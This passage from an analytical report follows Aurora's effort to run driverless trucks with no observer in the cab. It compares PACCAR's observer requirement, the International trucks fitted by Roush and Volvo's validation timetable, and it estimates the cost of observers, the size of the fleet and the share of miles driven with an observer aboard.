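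Someone with permission to take over would be more useful than someone without it. A person would probably react too slowly to a sudden loss of steering, but could deal with a gradual fault, such as a steady pull to the left or weakening brakes. If PACCAR's motive was technical, it most likely wanted a person who would intervene.

PACCAR was plausibly concerned about liability and its reputation, but neither chief executive gave that as a reason. PACCAR had far more to lose than to gain. In the second quarter of 2025, it delivered 39,300 trucks and took in $7.5 billion, while Aurora had $1 million of revenue, some of it from trips with safety drivers. If a PACCAR prototype part had caused a fatal crash with nobody at the wheel, PACCAR could have faced large legal damages and serious harm to its reputation with customers.

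On the July call, Urmson cited "nuclear verdicts" (very large jury awards) as a reason for trucking companies to buy Aurora's system, though a truck maker might see them as a reason to wait. But an observer ordered not to intervene would be an odd form of legal protection, because after a crash the victims' lawyers would ask why the person in the driver's seat had done nothing.

The evidence best supports the explanation that PACCAR was applying a routine rule. Urmson attributed the request to PACCAR's process, although his account of PACCAR's reasons is second-hand, and Feight answered Piecyk with what was in effect a general policy on unfinished products. Such a rule would also explain why Aurora's growing mileage made no difference. TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Feight still had no plans to take drivers out of PACCAR's autonomous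 trucks. The rule is closely related to the technical risk, since manufacturers have such rules because unfinished parts sometimes fail.

The most likely explanation is that PACCAR was applying its normal standard for unfinished parts and had little commercial reason to make an exception. This does not explain why the request became public only after the launch. When Piecyk asked about the other trucks, Feight did not say that the same rule applied to every autonomous PACCAR truck.

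## From October 2025 to December 2026: removing the observer on another maker's truck

In July 2025 Urmson expected the observer to leave the driver's seat when PACCAR launched its autonomy-enabled truck, but PACCAR would not give a date. By October Aurora had stopped waiting and bought LT Series tractors from International Motors, a competitor of PACCAR, a purchase it disclosed on 28 October. Aurora planned to start running trucks without an observer in the second quarter of 2026.

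### Trucks without a partner

Aurora already had some of the tractors on a closed test track but would not disclose how many it had bought, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Maday told analysts that Aurora was ordering them through International with "no co-development partnership". PACCAR and Volvo, by contrast, were working with Aurora on trucks that would leave the factory with the Aurora Driver installed.

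In October 2025 Urmson said Aurora would itself add the backup steering, braking and power that the International tractors needed. By February 2026 it had chosen Roush, an engineering and manufacturing company, to do this work. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora said it planned for Roush to be able to produce 20 trucks a week later in 2026.

In the letter, Aurora gave two reasons for the International fleet: it would add trucks soon, and it would allow driverless runs "without a partner-requested observer". Aurora used that phrase three times, making clear to shareholders that its partner had asked for the observer.

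### Who approved the International truck

Aurora approved removing the observer. In its release of 22 July 2026, Aurora said it had closed its safety case for the new truck and the new hardware before the launch, and that Roush was installing the redundant systems. The release did not mention any approval by International, and its list of 14 partners included PACCAR and two Volvo companies but not International.

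The public evidence shows only that International sold the trucks. Its engineers may have done more, because adding a second steering system is much easier with the truck maker's drawings and data. But nothing in Maday's remark or the release indicates that International had any say over when the driver's seat could be empty.

PACCAR developed the Peterbilt truck platform and judged some of its parts unfinished, but on the Internationals, Roush installs the backup systems and Aurora judges whether they are good enough. Aurora said its new hardware was built to last a million miles, but this applied to its own sensors and computers. It did not identify who makes the backup steering and brakes or publish test results for them, so outsiders know little more about these backups than they did about PACCAR's prototype parts.

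### The July 2026 launch

Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published on 6 May, still gave the second quarter as the target for the launch. Aurora announced the launch three weeks after that quarter ended. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the Internationals started on the Dallas to Houston route. The Peterbilts had started on the same route 15 months earlier.

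On the investor call of 29 July, transcribed in Aurora (2026), Urmson announced a second operation with nobody behind the wheel. Its trucks ran between Midland and Monahans in West Texas, carrying Detmar Logistics' loads of sand for oil and gas drilling. Aurora had said in February that Detmar's loads would go driverless only when the new fleet arrived.

A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the new trucks would be truly driverless, but that a roadside assistance specialist might sometimes sit in the back on longer routes. She said these specialists were not observers and would not handle or watch the truck's performance.

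A roadside specialist in the back has a new title but does much the same job that Aurora had described for its observers. The important change is that nobody sits within reach of the steering wheel and pedals at highway speed.

If a truck pulls over with nobody aboard, it is supposed to resume the trip by itself when it can. If it needs hands-on help, Aurora sends someone.

### Warning triangles

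Sending someone out makes it hard to meet the federal rule on warning triangles, which gives a driver ten minutes to set them out. Aurora's run from Fort Worth to El Paso is about 600 miles, and a helper could easily take hours to reach a truck stopped midway.

In October 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which had turned Aurora down in January, granted it a temporary waiver to use flashing beacons instead of warning triangles. But observers stayed in the driver's seats of the Peterbilts for months afterwards, which is good evidence that the triangle rule was not the reason they were there.

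The rule matters more for the Internationals, because it affects whether Aurora can send one out with nobody in it. Waivers of this kind last three months at most, so the October waiver would have run out long before July 2026 unless the agency renewed or replaced it. Aurora did not say in its launch release what permission its trucks were operating under by then. A specialist in the back could put out warning triangles, but Aurora did not give this as a reason for carrying one.

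### PACCAR's position in July 2026

Six days after Aurora announced the launch, Feight told PACCAR's investors that the company had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time". He also said PACCAR was happy with its progress with Aurora, Stack and Kodiak. His position had barely changed in a year, although Aurora's trucks had covered more than 400,000 driverless miles in that time.

Some Peterbilts already ran with nobody in the cab, as Transport Topics reported in *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Atlas Energy Solutions operates these trucks, which use Kodiak's self-driving system, on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico.

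Transport Topics did not report whether PACCAR had agreed to this. If it had, PACCAR's rule must allow some unfinished autonomous trucks to run without a person in them. PACCAR may care mainly about parts failing near other people's cars, and a private road has few of those. If PACCAR had not agreed, the Atlas trucks show that a customer can run a Peterbilt with no one in the cab without PACCAR's approval, at least on private land. Either way, Feight did not explain this exception to PACCAR's policy.

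Urmson said on the July call that Aurora would phase out its first-generation technology on its own Peterbilts, Trucking Dive reported. The observer's job on those Peterbilts may therefore end because Aurora retires the trucks, without PACCAR ever agreeing to let them run with an empty driver's seat.

The partnership continued. In Aurora's February letter, PACCAR's technology chief, John Rich, said the two companies were "jointly defining the path to a scalable launch" of Aurora's third-generation hardware on PACCAR's future truck platform. PACCAR would build those trucks on its own assembly lines. Aurora used nearly the same sentence in its May letter, and Urmson repeated it in July, according to TTNews. None of the three versions included a date.

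Aumovio, the supplier that used to be Continental's automotive business, plans to start manufacturing the third-generation hardware kit in the second half of 2027. A factory-built PACCAR truck with that kit is therefore unlikely before then, and PACCAR would still have to decide whether to let it run without a driver.

### Volvo's slower route

Volvo had also kept the decision about whether a human sat in the driver's seat, but it was willing to name a date. By February 2026 the first Volvo VNL Autonomous trucks with the Aurora Driver had come off a pilot line at Volvo's factory in New River Valley, Virginia. Aurora said it would add them to its driverless fleet once Volvo had validated the "vehicle-level firmware", the software built into the vehicle's own components, such as its brake and steering controllers.

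These Volvos carry the same second-generation Aurora hardware as the Internationals. Aurora judged that hardware ready for an empty driver's seat in July 2026, but Volvo planned to keep safety drivers in its trucks until the first quarter of 2027. The gap of roughly five to eight months is the best available measure of how long a truck maker's own validation can delay a truck after Aurora is satisfied with its own work. The measure is rough because Volvo may also have had commercial reasons for its timetable.

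| Truck | Who provides the backup systems | Driver's seat in July 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterbilt (PACCAR) | PACCAR | Observer | Aurora phases out its current trucks |
| International LT | Roush installs them for Aurora | Empty | Most of a fleet of about 200 by the end of 2026 |
| Volvo VNL Autonomous | Volvo | Safety driver | Empty seat in the first quarter of 2027 |

Volvo started selling the service while an observer still sat in the driver's seat. Its autonomous division began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston for the logistics company DSV in May 2026 and for AVI-SPL, a technology company, in June. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Volvo and its partners launched another service in Texas in October. Volvo planned to build hundreds of the trucks in 2027.

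### Whether the request really had no impact

In May 2025 Urmson had written that PACCAR's request would not affect Aurora's near, mid or long-term plans. In the near term, Aurora had been aiming in late 2024 for up to 10 driverless trucks at launch and tens by the end of 2025, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary* (2026).

| Date | Driverless trucks | Driverless miles since launch |
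|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | 2 a day | over 6,000 |
| June and July 2025 | 3 | over 20,000 |
| October 2025 | 5 | over 100,000 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | 10, then fewer | over 250,000 |
| April 2026 | a "leaner active fleet" | over 370,000 |
| End of June 2026 | not given | nearly 440,000 |

"Tens" of trucks has to mean at least 20, so Aurora got at most halfway to its goal. It reached 10 trucks in December, about eight months after it had hoped to launch with that many, and then cut the fleet again in early 2026. Aurora said it did this to free up trucks for validating new routes and to prepare for the new hardware.

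Aurora did better on its promise to serve El Paso and Phoenix by the end of 2025. It opened the route from Fort Worth to El Paso in October, when FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* gave January 2026 as the date for Phoenix. In February 2026, Aurora still expected to reach its long-term financial goal of positive free cash flow in 2028.

PACCAR is not to blame for all of the shortfall in Aurora's fleet. Aurora launched with one truck, not 10, almost three weeks before it announced PACCAR's request, though PACCAR may have been objecting in private by then. And by Aurora's own way of counting, 20 trucks with 20 observers would have met its target.

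Aurora had other reasons to go slowly. Bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. The trucks could not run driverless at night until the summer, and Aurora (2025) announced that change on 30 July. Aurora also expected its second-generation hardware to cost half as much as the first, which was a good reason not to build dozens of trucks with the older hardware.

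But PACCAR's request made the old trucks even less attractive, and it shaped what Aurora did next. Aurora named driverless runs without the "partner-requested observer" as one of the two benefits of the International fleet, so removing the observer was a reason to bring in another company's truck. Urmson's claim that the request had no impact was therefore wrong about Aurora's mid-term plans, though it has held up so far for the long-term ones. TTNews wrote that the request had set back Aurora's ambitions "somewhat", which seems about right.

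Aurora also needed money for the new fleet. It spent $31 million on capital items in 2025 and expected to spend about $150 million in 2026, mostly to expand capacity. PACCAR is not responsible for the whole increase, since owning 200 trucks of any make would have required Aurora to pay for them. Aurora plans to start selling trucks to customers in 2027 and charging them to use the Aurora Driver, so that customers pay for the vehicles.

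### What an observer costs

Urmson told investors in July 2025 that the cost of the observer was minimal. As a rough check, suppose an observer costs Aurora $100,000 a year, including benefits, and works 40 hours a week. If a truck runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, which is about what Aurora plans for Detmar, it needs an observer for 140 hours a week. That takes 3.5 observers, who cost $350,000 a year.

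For the three trucks Aurora had at the time, that comes to about $1 million a year. Aurora lost $201 million in that quarter alone, so Urmson was right that the observers hardly mattered.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the fleet Aurora wants. Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. Observers would cost seven-eighths of that, not counting fuel. The salary is a guess, but even if it were halved, observers would still cost almost half of the revenue.

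This problem is worse on long routes. Aurora's run from Fort Worth to Phoenix is over 1,000 miles, and the 11-hour limit on human driving allows only about 715 miles at 65 mph. An observer who might have to finish the trip by hand would probably need a second driver or a rest stop. Aurora's main selling point on that route is that its truck can complete the trip without either.

Aurora expected revenue of $14 million to $16 million in 2026, up from $3 million in 2025. It expected more than half of the 2026 revenue to come in the last quarter, after many trucks without observers had joined the fleet.

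### The fleet in the second half of 2026

On 29 July 2026 Urmson said that 25 trucks were operating and that "a handful" of them were Internationals. He expected 20 to 25 Internationals by the end of September and a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year.

The 25 trucks may not all have been driverless. In his prepared remarks on the same call, Urmson forecast 20 to 25 driverless trucks by the end of September, which would have meant no growth if Aurora already had 25. Either some of the trucks in July had safety drivers, or Aurora planned to retire Peterbilts about as fast as the Internationals arrived.

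The year-end target depends on Roush, which was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or about 20 a week, in October. If Roush got there by mid-October, it could finish about 220 trucks by the end of the year, just enough to meet the target. If it took until mid-November, it would finish only about 130 at that rate, and Aurora would probably miss the target.

These are production forecasts from July, not counts of trucks on the road. Aurora was still optimistic on 8 October, when a FleetOwner headline reported that it forecast 2027 revenue 150% higher than "late this year". If the baseline is the $80 million annual rate that Aurora expected to reach by December, that implies about $200 million in 2027. At the start of December 2026, Aurora had a few weeks left to reach 200 trucks.

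### How many of the miles had an observer

Aurora did not report separately the driverless miles it drove with an observer in the driver's seat, but the dates allow a good estimate of them. Its driverless total was a little over 6,000 miles when it announced PACCAR's request in May 2025, and nearly 440,000 by the end of June 2026. It did not announce the launch of the International fleet until July 2026.

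So about 434,000 of the 440,000 miles, or nearly 99%, probably had an observer in the driver's seat. The share would be slightly lower if some International trucks had started work before the end of June. Observers also rode in the back for some of the first 6,000 miles.

Aurora reported no collisions attributed to its system over the whole distance. That is useful evidence about the software if the observers did not use the controls. It is weaker evidence about trucks with nobody in the front, because Aurora has not published how often, if ever, an observer took over while a truck was moving.

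Driverless miles were also a small part of Aurora's freight business. Its total commercial miles, including loads with safety drivers, rose from 4.5 million at the end of January 2026 to 5.3 million at the end of April. The driverless total rose by about 120,000 over roughly the same period, so about six in every seven commercial miles driven in those months still had a safety driver.

Aurora said the driverless trucks it ran for Werner, a large trucking company, were each averaging more than 4,000 miles a week. At that pace, two or three trucks could have driven all 120,000 driverless miles in the period.
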